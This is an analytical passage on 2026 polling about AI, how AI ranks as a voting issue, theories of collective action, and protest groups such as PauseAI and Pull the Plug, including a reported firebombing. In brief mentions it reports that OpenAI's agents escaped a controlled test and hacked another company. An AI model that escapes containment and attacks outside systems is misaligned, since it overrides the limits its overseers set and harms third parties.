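Poll results depend at least as much on whether people can easily say "not sure" as on the wording of the question. In September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while half were unsure or did not answer. Within weeks, the ABC poll, which Ipsos also conducted, found 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good, so almost everyone picked a side. The questions differed somewhat, but it looks as if many people with no settled view say "good" when they have to choose. If so, committed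 critics outnumber committed enthusiasts by far more than 57 to 42. The extreme answers in the ABC poll also suggest this, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. In Britain, King's College London (2026) found in April that between a quarter and a third of people chose "don't know" on each of a series of questions about AI.

### Stopping, slowing and regulating

Support for a pause varies just as widely, mostly because polls offer different alternatives. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development, 31% favoured continuing and 22% were unsure. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to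 slow down.

If a poll's only options are pausing AI development and continuing it, people who want it to slow down probably choose the pause. Many choose a middle option when there is one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's condition that safety be proven also makes a pause sound more reasonable. Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development as well, so many must have supported both that and a pause, which they could do because they weren't asked to choose between them.

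The proportion who would choose a halt over a slowdown is therefore probably nearer 30% than 65%. Support for at least slowing down is much broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% chose either stopping or slowing, and 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Here too, the figure is lower when respondents can easily avoid taking a side. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while about a third were unsure or gave no answer.

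Regulation gets the largest majorities. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% of all adults called it "very important". 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But respondents could take "guardrails" and "standards" to mean whatever rules they like, so these majorities could easily split over a particular bill.

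### Fear stayed level while action grew

The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 62% in October 2026 was roughly the same as in August 2025. It may have been level for longer. *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (Reuters, 2023) reported that 61% of Americans believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation, although the question was different and the poll covered all adults, not only voters.

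Between August 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, researchers resigned publicly, and AI went from a minor subject to a campaign issue. If the share of voters who feared for humankind was the same at the end of this period as at the start, growth in that share cannot explain why more people acted.

People who already thought AI could endanger humanity might still have become more afraid. Someone who told a pollster this in 2025 can only give the same answer in 2026, even if they are much more frightened. A graded question like Quinnipiac's, repeated over time, could show this change.

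Other worries did grow. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI in general also cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. Opinion therefore probably hardened in early 2026 more because of AI's effects on everyday life than because of fears of extinction. That would fit with how much public action has focused on data centres.

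Alternatively, public opinion may have had little effect on mobilisation in 2026, and people may have acted because they finally had a ballot measure to vote on or a group to join.

National polls are of little help in deciding between these explanations because so few people act. One per cent of American adults is more than two million people, enough for a very large protest movement. If that one per cent went from mild worry to weekly campaigning, a poll of a thousand or so adults would almost certainly miss it. The polling figure rules out a large rise in the number of people who think AI could endanger humankind, but a small group could still have become much more determined.

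### Firm opinions and improvised ones

People will usually answer a pollster's question even if they have never thought about the topic. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

Many respondents in the conjoint experiment were evidently not thinking hard about AI governance. They chose the proposal listed first 56% of the time, and being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as being about safety did. About 39% also failed a demanding attention check, which told them to tick only "radio" and "TikTok" whatever their real sources of news. Neither problem biases the main results much, since the order was random and attentive respondents had slightly stronger preferences.

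The order of the topics gives a better idea of which preferences were firm. The preference for safety was about as strong in the first set of questions as in the later ones, so people seem to have held it before the survey. The preference for government over technology firms was 4 points stronger in the second set and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. It averaged only about 3 points overall, so it must have been close to zero in the first set, and respondents seem to have formed much of it during the survey. Campaigners can probably rely on the public to want safe AI, but should be more careful about claiming that it wants any particular regulator.

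Asking people about their worries without suggesting answers is a good way to find out what is on their minds. In the German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed, interviewers asked people who saw AI as a risk to explain why in their own words, then sorted the answers into themes such as job losses and loss of control. People who bring up loss of control unaided have probably thought about it before, which may not be true of those who agree with a statement that AI will become uncontrollable. Their answers are still partly prompted, because the interviewer has already brought up AI. When voters in Jain's study had to name the two issues most important to them, only 6% named AI.

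Trade-off questions show whether people still want something when it has a downside, but only if they see it as a downside. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would welcome a slowdown. Reuters/Ipsos set a better test in September 2026 by asking which mattered more, developing AI safely and responsibly or staying ahead of the rest of the world. Safety won by 73% to 23%. In the American part of the conjoint, safety proposals won roughly 65% of direct contests with innovation proposals, by the same calculation as before. The fairly similar results from two such different methods are good evidence that the preference is real. Neither method required people to give up money, a job or a medical treatment, and support might well shrink if they had to.

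Repeated interviews with the same people show whether individuals keep their opinions. Most polls that track views on AI use a new sample each time, which can hide many changes of opinion. Suppose 62 out of 100 people say AI could endanger humankind, and a year later 20 of them have changed to no while 20 others have changed to yes. The total is still 62, but 40 people have changed their answers. The steady Reuters/Ipsos figure could therefore mean that voters have a settled belief or that many of them are answering almost at random.

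Interviewing the same people again would distinguish between these possibilities, and Dreksler, Law and colleagues list the shortage of good tracking studies among the main gaps in research on AI opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center made a start with *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking its standing panel of American adults the same core questions in February–March and June–July 2026.

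Even a stable poll answer may not predict how people will react once a danger becomes real. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

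## How AI ranks against other political issues

AI was a middling issue for American voters before the 2026 midterms. A month before the election, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues would be to their vote for Congress. AI ranked 11th, with 44% calling it very important. The economy ranked first with 84%, and environment and climate policy ranked 13th with 41%.

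AI's exact rank means little because abortion, gun policy, AI, the size of the federal government and climate were all within five points of one another. A slightly different sample could have put AI anywhere from about 9th to 13th. Its below-average score is more informative. The percentages for Pew's 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important, and the average issue got 51%. Most voters did not call AI very important.

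### What the party gap adds

The table shows the share of voters who called each of five issues very important, with separate columns for supporters of Republican and Democratic candidates. The last column is the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

| Issue | Rank of 16 | All voters | Republican supporters | Democratic supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 1 | 84% | 82% | 88% | 6 |
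| Immigration | 5 | 59% | 72% | 53% | 19 |
| Abortion | 9 | 46% | 43% | 49% | 6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 11 | 44% | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Environment and climate policy | 13 | 41% | 15% | 66% | 51 |

An issue's rank roughly indicates how many voters a candidate might lose by ignoring it, and the gap between its ranks among the two parties' supporters shows whose voters they are. No candidate can ignore the economy. Climate ranks 5th among Democratic supporters and 14th among Republican ones, so a Republican can safely ignore it but a Democrat can't. AI has almost the same overall score as climate, but the voters who care about it are spread more evenly between the parties, and it ranks 9th among Democratic supporters and 12th among Republican ones. So neither party's voters were forcing candidates to take up AI, but neither party could dismiss it as the other side's cause.

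The 20-point gap on AI probably exaggerates how far it had become a Democratic issue. Democratic supporters gave higher ratings to most items on Pew's list, by an average of 13 points, or 10 excluding an item about investigating Trump. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports the same tendency in Gallup's polling. Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) also found that 63% of those backing Democratic candidates were extremely motivated to vote, compared with 46% of those backing Republicans. Democratic supporters' general tendency to give higher ratings could account for half or more of the gap on AI.

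A partisan gap in how important people find an issue doesn't show that the parties' supporters disagree about what to do. The gap on abortion is only 6 points because both sides care about it, although they want opposite things. On AI, by contrast, Democratic supporters care more, but supporters of both parties are more likely to dislike than to like a politician who backs local data centres. The two sides were also about equally worried about AI early in the year. They may therefore differ more in how important they find AI than in their attitudes to it, unless those attitudes had moved apart by October.

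Many Americans also agreed with neither party on AI. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda et al., 2026) asked which party they agreed with in 12 policy areas. On AI, 51% said "neither", 23% the Republicans and 22% the Democrats. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. This may have lowered AI's place in the Pew ranking, which was based on how important each issue was to people's votes. Someone could worry a lot about AI but say it was not very important to their vote because both candidates seemed equally bad on it.

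### Why AI scores 56% in one poll and 4% in another

In CNN's exit poll for the midterms, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor, which gives the 56% that Politico reported. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Far more voters, roughly nine in ten, called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

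Figures for AI in polls before the election ranged from 44% down to 4% or less. The lowest figures came from questions that limited how many issues people could choose.

Four polls measured the importance of issues in different ways. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about issues one at a time, and respondents could call each "one of the most important" or just important. *Voters More Worried About Iran War Than Immigration Or Crime* (Malley, 2026) describes this scale, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results for AI. Gallup had voters rate 11 topics that month and counted how many called each one "extremely important". Its list included data centre construction, and climate change came last, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. For its *June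 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the polling firm Echelon Insights had likely voters choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. Daniller and colleagues asked voters in July to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss.

| Poll | Answer counted | AI | Economy or cost of living | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
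| Pew Research Center, October | Very important to their vote | 44% | 84% | 41% |
| AP-NORC, October (EconoTimes) | One of the most important issues | 35% | 85% | not reported |
| Gallup, October (EconoTimes, UA.News) | Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data centres) | 50% | 29% |
| Echelon Insights, June | One of the two biggest issues | 4% | 46% | 6% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | The one issue named | under 4% | 29% | under 4% |

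In the first three polls, respondents could call every issue important, so the results depend mostly on how strong an answer the pollster counts. In CNN's poll 23% called AI "crucial", and in Gallup's 30% called it "extremely important", while 44% called it "very important", a looser standard.

When people must choose one top issue, they can no longer rate several as highly important. The clearest example is a Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked the same people both kinds of question just before the midterm elections, described in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). Asked separately about data centres, 42% of registered voters said that limiting their construction was very important or the most important issue. Asked for the top issue deciding their vote, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves about 13% for every other subject,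 including AI, so at least two-thirds of the voters in the 42% must have put another issue first.

The questions also differ because Echelon asked about the country's problems, while Pew and Gallup asked about the respondent's own vote. The psychological research on issue importance found that personal importance is the better guide to what people do.

A forced choice can also hide concern about AI inside other answers. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may choose "jobs and the economy", and someone who blames a data centre for higher electricity bills may choose "cost of living". Malley points out a similar overlap with the Iran war, which had pushed up the petrol prices that voters complained about as an economic issue. The published tables don't show how many economic answers were partly about AI.

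AI's percentage was about a tenth as high when people had to choose between issues as when they rated each one, but its rank hardly changed. It came 11th of 16 in Pew's ratings and joint 10th of 16 in Echelon's combined first and second choices, level with taxes and drug abuse. Education ranked 4th in Pew's ratings, with 62%, but joint last in Echelon's poll, with 2%. Most people will call education very important if asked, but few see it as the country's most urgent problem. The polls had different dates and lists of issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that concern about AI was no more superficial than concern about most issues, and considerably less superficial than concern about schools.

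An issue can hurt a party even when very few people name it as the top problem when asked to pick one, as abortion hurt Republicans in the 2022 midterms. Before the election, 42% of American voters told Gallup that abortion was extremely important to their vote, while only 4% of Americans had named it the nation's most important problem a month earlier, according to The Center Square's *Economic issues are voters' top priority, polling finds*. Abortion was an unusual case, though, because people had just lost a right.

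An issue's rank also depends on which other issues the poll lists. In September, Emerson's poll put AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, alongside the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration, according to Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026). Because jobs, tariffs and petrol prices are listed separately, the economy takes several places near the top, which makes a simple ranking fairly meaningless.

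The forced choice is probably the most useful of these measures for studying mobilisation, because people who put an issue first are the most likely to give it their time and money. But only 1% of Echelon's 1,012 respondents put AI first, and about ten people are too few to show what kind of person does so. Ratings are more useful for judging how many voters a candidate could annoy by siding with AI companies.

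Congressional staff expected voters to give AI low priority, much as the forced-choice polls found. In April 2026 Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. AI and data centres were chosen by 6%, and inflation and the cost of living by 93%. Democratic and Republican staff barely differed. If they advised members of Congress accordingly, those members had little reason that spring to expect trouble over AI, although within months it was in campaign advertisements across the country.

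### AI compared with other threats

AI ranks much higher as a threat than as a voting issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration. Yet in Pew's ranking, 59% of voters called immigration very important to their vote, compared with 44% for AI. People can call something a threat even if they think the danger is mild or distant, or doubt that any politician will do much about it. Voters also had a clearer choice on immigration, where only 21% of Americans agreed with neither party, less than half the figure for AI. As far as these polls can show, seeing AI as a bigger threat than immigration did not make people more willing to vote on it.

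The comparison also covers only workers. Voters may care about immigration because of crime, national identity or the treatment of migrants, and none of these would show up in a question about jobs.

AI again ranked in the middle when Pew asked specifically about economic worries. Half of Americans were very concerned about its role in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). About as many (48%) were very concerned about people who want work being unable to find it, and far fewer (21%) about the stock market. More were very concerned about the cost of petrol and energy (74%), food and consumer goods (73%), healthcare (69%) and housing (66%). People are already paying these costs, whereas much of what they fear from AI has yet to happen to them.

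Such worries can change quickly. The share of people very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose from 43% in January 2026, before the war with Iran, to 74% by early October. AI's middling rank in one autumn is therefore a poor predictor of its rank a year later.

All these rankings are American and come from a year of war and rising prices, so they don't show where AI would rank in a British, German or Japanese election. The most useful European comparison is about causes of human extinction, and it dates from before the surge of 2026. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list, without prompts, the three things most likely to wipe out humanity within 100 years. An estimated 58% of the public would mention climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction,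 37% pandemics, and 25% cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. An estimated 9% would mention AI, just behind natural disasters. The paper also cites an earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, which used the same kind of question and found that about 7% of respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands mentioned AI.

A larger share of people chose AI when it was on a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll, also in Britain, 17% picked AI or robots as a likely cause of extinction. For climate change, the share was higher in the open answers, at 58% compared with 38% on YouGov's list. Elsey and Moss think this is partly because nearly everyone in their survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have ticked about two on average. The extra answers should have raised the open figure for AI too, which makes its fall by almost half more striking.

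One possible explanation for the survey result is that people don't think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it. Another is that they think of it but worry about looking silly. Publicity would be valuable to campaigners if the first explanation is right, while hearing respectable people call AI an extinction risk might matter more if the second is. The survey cannot distinguish between the two.

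People appear far more afraid of AI when asked about it directly. In an earlier survey of Americans, also by Elsey and Moss's organisation, Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In the Existential Risk Observatory's survey, only about 7% of Americans had mentioned AI unprompted.

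Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, seemed the most likely to name AI in the British survey, even though the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. Elsey and Moss treat this result cautiously and suggest that Reform voters had room for AI among their three answers because they were less likely to name climate change. Similarly, AI could rise in a forced-choice poll of American voters if the Iran war ended and petrol became cheaper, even if nobody became more worried about AI.

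## Why worried people seldom act, and who does

In 2023, 60% of British people wanted their government to do more to regulate AI. If the same share still did in November 2026, that was some 30 million adults, of whom only about one in 30,000 joined PauseAI's London march that month. Economists tend to explain such gaps by individuals' reasons for staying at home, while many sociologists point to organisers' shortage of money, staff and contacts.

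### The participation rule

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will often fail to pursue it together. The problem arises with public goods, which are benefits that nobody can withhold from people who didn't help bring them about. A global pause on AI would be a public good because, if it prevented a catastrophe, it would protect people whether or not they had marched for it. Each person can therefore leave the marching to others, and if enough people do, there will be no pause, even if everyone wants one.

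Olson expected small groups to organise more easily, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Large groups usually have to offer something that only members receive, such as the legal help unions provide. A few AI companies with billions at stake in one bill are a small group, while the millions of people who might favour the bill are a very large one. So the theory predicts that the industry will lobby heavily and the public very little, however popular the bill is.

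The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put similar reasoning into a formula in 1968 to explain why anyone votes. It works for other political acts too. A person acts if

p × B + D > C

B is what success would be worth to the person, and p is the chance that their act decides the outcome. D is the satisfaction of taking part, which people get whether or not they win. C is the time and money the act takes and the risk it carries.

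Suppose a woman in Reading is deciding whether to take the train to London to march for a global AI pause, and whether to sign a petition against a data centre next to her house. The figures in this example are invented.

| | March for a global pause | Petition against the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| B, the value of success to her | £1,000,000 | £5,000 |
| p, the chance that her act decides it | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
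| p × B | £0.001 | £2.50 |
| D, satisfaction | £20 | £0.50 |
| C, cost | £30 | £1 |
| p × B + D − C | about −£10 | +£2 |
| What she does | Stays at home | Signs |

She values the pause 200 times as much as stopping the data centre, but she signs the petition and skips the march. Frightening her further would hardly help, because doubling B to £2 million would only raise p × B from a tenth of a penny to a fifth. To get her onto the train by raising p alone, organisers would have to convince her that her chance of deciding the matter was better than 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the table. They would do better to offer her a lift or make the day more enjoyable. The example also shows how action could surge in 2026 while the share of voters who feared for humankind stayed the same.

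The result changes if she cares about strangers. If she would pay £2 for the safety of each of the world's 8 billion people, B becomes £16 billion and p × B becomes £16, enough to justify the trip to London. Extinction is unusual among political issues because the benefit of preventing it is so large that even a tiny p can matter to an altruist. This may be why a small number of people give up so much over it. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put an astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years. She told the magazine that she cries about it a few times a week because she loves everyone and doesn't want the world to end.

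And p is not always tiny. A company can ignore a member of the public more easily than an engineer it needs. Waging Nonviolence recounts that Google workers walked out over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for using AI and drones in warfare, and that Google backed out of it. Politicians also hear so little about AI that one letter can matter. PauseAI's Australian volunteers say a single letter from Tasmania was enough to get the offer of a meeting with an MP. They said this in a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for money and help by two of the group's organisers, da Rui and Fournes.

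Writing such a letter can take surprisingly long, though. One of the Australians spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician. PauseAI now has a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. The tool may partly defeat its own purpose, since da Rui and Fournes also argue that politicians take such messages seriously because they show that voters gave up time to write.

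### What the rule leaves out

The rule's weak point is D. Any sacrifice that p × B can't explain can be attributed to the satisfaction the person must have got from it, so no behaviour could ever contradict the rule. At the London march of February 2026, a Transformer reporter met a picture-book maker who had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". One could count those hours as a cost and add a larger D to balance them, but it is more informative to say that she was angry about companies using her work without permission.

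People also act because somebody asks them to. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared volunteers who took part in Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, with those who applied and then withdrew. According to da Rui and Fournes's summary of the study, ties to other participants and previous organising experience separated the two groups better than strength of conviction did. Everyone had been committed enough to apply, so the study can't show that conviction is unimportant. But it suggests that the people already worried about AI who march will mostly be those with a friend who is going.

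Friends can also discourage people from acting. Later work by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen found that a social tie draws someone into a movement when joining fits an identity they already have, such as being a parent. A colleague who finds the subject embarrassing makes joining less likely. Da Rui and Fournes compare voicing fears about AI to choosing an empty restaurant for a date. If the meal is bad, the person who chose the restaurant gets all the blame, but nobody gets blamed for choosing the crowded one next door. Each person who speaks up therefore makes speaking up a little safer for the next. The participation rule treats C as fixed, so it leaves out this effect, which could make a movement grow suddenly.

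Belief that the group can win also seems to matter, although p covers only the difference one person makes. Activists don't seem to follow a strict reading of the rule, under which a person who is sure the movement will win without them should stay at home. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, had never taken direct action before she helped disrupt a technology industry dinner in London in autumn 2026. She wanted to show people that they "don't have to feel powerless", according to a Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva. If she is typical, warnings that AI is unstoppable may discourage the people they frighten from acting.

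### Money, organisers and networks

Resource mobilisation theory, which John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out in 1977, starts from the observation that grievances are always plentiful. Most never produce a movement. McCarthy and Zald thought that whether one does depends on scarce resources, such as money, skilled organisers, premises and existing networks, and on people who know how to combine them. They also stressed that much of the money comes from sympathisers who don't expect to gain personally.

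PauseAI had many sympathisers but little money. According to da Rui and Fournes, it spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and about June 2026 while building a presence in more than 15 countries, or about $13,000 per country per year. Leading the Future, the industry's campaign fund, started with more than 160 times PauseAI's three-year total. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and across the federation they were arriving faster than PauseAI could take them in. PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026, and asked for $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned.

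A PauseAI protest in London in February 2025 was smaller than previous ones, though public worry about AI had not dipped that month, as far as anyone knows. Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, explained that he had been busy and had put far less work into it, and said that attendance always depended strongly on the work that went into organising. Miller's admission reflected poorly on him, so it is better evidence than a fundraising appeal, which is bound to say that money is the bottleneck.

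The British branch cost around £100,000 a year, which PauseAI's global organisation paid until mid-2026. PauseAI France has over a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. PauseAI US is a separate organisation that raises its own money. Da Rui and Fournes were asking for larger sums from people who already fund AI safety work, many of whom have professional ties to the field.

Pull the Plug grew quickly after its launch in January 2026, with help from an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, according to Formosa Deportiva. By October it had about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. Pull The Plug's *About Us* lists a team of five, including a fundraiser who seeks money from members, foundations and individuals. As McCarthy and Zald would expect, a wealthy sympathiser is paying for other people's activism. Critics could also object to this funding, since the group campaigns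 against a handful of technology companies deciding everything in private.

Social Change Lab, which studies protest, offered a different explanation in a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence. It listed resources as one of five things a movement needs, alongside grievances, trigger events, leaders and political opportunities. It argued that the grievances were weak because people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. The polls make this hard to accept as a claim about opinion, but it is more plausible as a claim about anger, which a question about being "concerned" doesn't measure.

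The events of September 2026 are hard to explain by resources alone. PauseAI normally got about 50 volunteer sign-ups a week. The figure doubled to about 100 after news that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, then reached 681 in the week the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, Formosa Deportiva reported. PauseAI's resources had not grown 14-fold. The participation rule explains the rise better, because filling in a form takes so little effort that a small increase in motivation can be enough to make many people sign up.

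News can apparently bring in sign-ups within days, but getting those people to march takes organisers and time. A San Francisco march held days after the resignation drew only dozens, while PauseAI's London march two months later drew far more.

### Counting the marchers

Figures for these groups are imprecise and often measure different things. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the British campaign within days of the resignation. That is hard to reconcile with 681 volunteers worldwide unless most of those who signed up only joined a mailing list or signed something. If so, at most 3–4% offered to do any work.

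Fewer still act regularly. In early 2026 Miller estimated that the British branch had about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to events. Pull the Plug's audience is also much larger than its membership. One of its activists interrupted an AI conference with a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram, about 500 for every member of the group.

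Transformer reported that attendance at the February 2026 march peaked at 300, and that Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. One account put the November march at roughly 1,000 people, but News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported only "hundreds". *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) also gives "hundreds" for the 5 December march by Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

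PauseAI's British branch claimed in early 2026 that attendance at its protests was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 in February would grow to a little over 700 by late November. A crowd of 1,000 would exceed that prediction, while "hundreds" could be above or below it. The starting figure is also doubtful, because about half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug. If PauseAI's own share was 150, its growth was much faster than claimed. Miller has said that nobody should treat the seven-month figure as precise.

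Even if the trend is real, it starts from almost nothing. Foot reports that only two people, one of them Miller, came to the branch's first protest in 2023. Organisers of a march against the far right in London in March 2026 claimed that half a million people attended, according to Henrys in *Half a million gather in London for biggest anti-far right demo*. If PauseAI doubled its numbers every seven months from 1,000, it would match that in early 2032.

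Crowds this small are almost useless for gauging public opinion, since one energetic organiser can double them, but they are more useful for seeing who acts first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the protesters in San Francisco in March 2026 as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white. The London crowd in February was more mixed and included musicians, illustrators and people with computing degrees. Many of PauseAI's British members had never campaigned before, whereas some of Pull the Plug's came from the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Those recruits brought skills and contacts that PauseAI has had to build from scratch.

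### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Campaigners have long disagreed about which dangers to campaign on. One camp, usually called AI ethics, concentrates on harms that are already happening, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission. The other, AI safety, concentrates on catastrophe. Safety campaigners have worried that talking about everyday harms would draw attention away from extinction, while many in the ethics camp think talking about extinction distracts from people who are suffering now.

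The February march was an attempt to get past this. PauseAI billed it as the first coalition march of AI activist groups, and the speakers covered extinction, jobs, art and corporate power. The organisers did not have to agree on a single remedy. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition asked the government for a global pause on frontier research and for binding citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public would decide how to use AI. These demands could conflict, because an assembly might well decide against a pause.

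Da Rui and Fournes say that, in discussions after the march, people who had come about present-day harms moved towards supporting a pause without being pushed. This is an organiser's account of a friendly crowd. By the autumn the two groups were marching separately. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, privacy, copyright and the environment, but did not mention extinction. It invited people to join climate, anti-racist, trade union or student blocs.

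A coalition has to trade numbers against unity. The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, a list that PauseAI uses in its planning. Adding illustrators and climate activists to a march for a pause raises the numbers, but an MP looking at the placards may then struggle to tell what would satisfy the crowd. PauseAI tries to manage this by recruiting broadly while keeping its lobbying narrow. It ran a campaign on jobs to introduce the subject of catastrophic risk. A director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, but the branch keeps its message to politicians on extinction. That could become difficult if members start to ask why nobody is lobbying on the issues that led them to join.

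A wider coalition formed in the United States around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which displays the logos of about 40 organisations. They range from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to Progressive Democrats of America, and from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk. In resource mobilisation terms, the unions and churches are the most valuable signatories because they already have members, meeting places and paid organisers, all of which PauseAI lacks. The coalition would gain much more from a teachers' union assigning staff to the issue than from another 40 organisations adding their logos.

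### Whether militants help or hurt moderates

PauseAI lost some of its most determined supporters because it bans illegal protest. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through the group and wanted to use civil disobedience, so they helped start Stop AI, according to Morgan (2026). Its members blocked entrances to OpenAI's offices and chained doors shut. Reichstadter later left and spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2025.

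Stop AI then argued internally over its message about extinction. A new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted to broaden the message because people who become too scared tend to shut down, and Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November 2025. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place that month because of an incident involving Kirchner.

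On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years, and had written online about existential risk. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", as quoted by Transformer. AI safety insiders also condemned the attack, but many people on Instagram and Reddit cheered it.

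Critics asked whether the campaigners' language was partly to blame. The technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Both could be right. The claim that AI might kill everyone might have influenced one man, even though very few of the millions of people who have heard it have attacked anybody.

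Transformer suggested that the attack was a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn anger into political action. Lubrano has similarly predicted more violence if governments ignore demands for accountability. The idea is plausible, but this case is weak evidence for it because the suspect had already found a peaceful group and talked to its members.

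Most militant action has been much milder than this. Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent, and at the dinner that Emma helped disrupt, her companions unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, still calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He told the Guardian that it would provoke "an immune response" from society and let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. In their article, Fournes and da Rui take a more favourable view of militants. They include radical activists who widen the range of acceptable opinion among the roles a movement needs, but rule out alliances with anyone likely to foster violence.

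Research on other movements partly supports both sides. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money as radical ones became prominent. In experiments on animal rights and climate activism, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that radical tactics by one faction increased support for a moderate faction, which looked more reasonable by comparison. But Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had found in 2020 that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them. These results are compatible if moderates benefit only when the public can tell them apart from the radicals.

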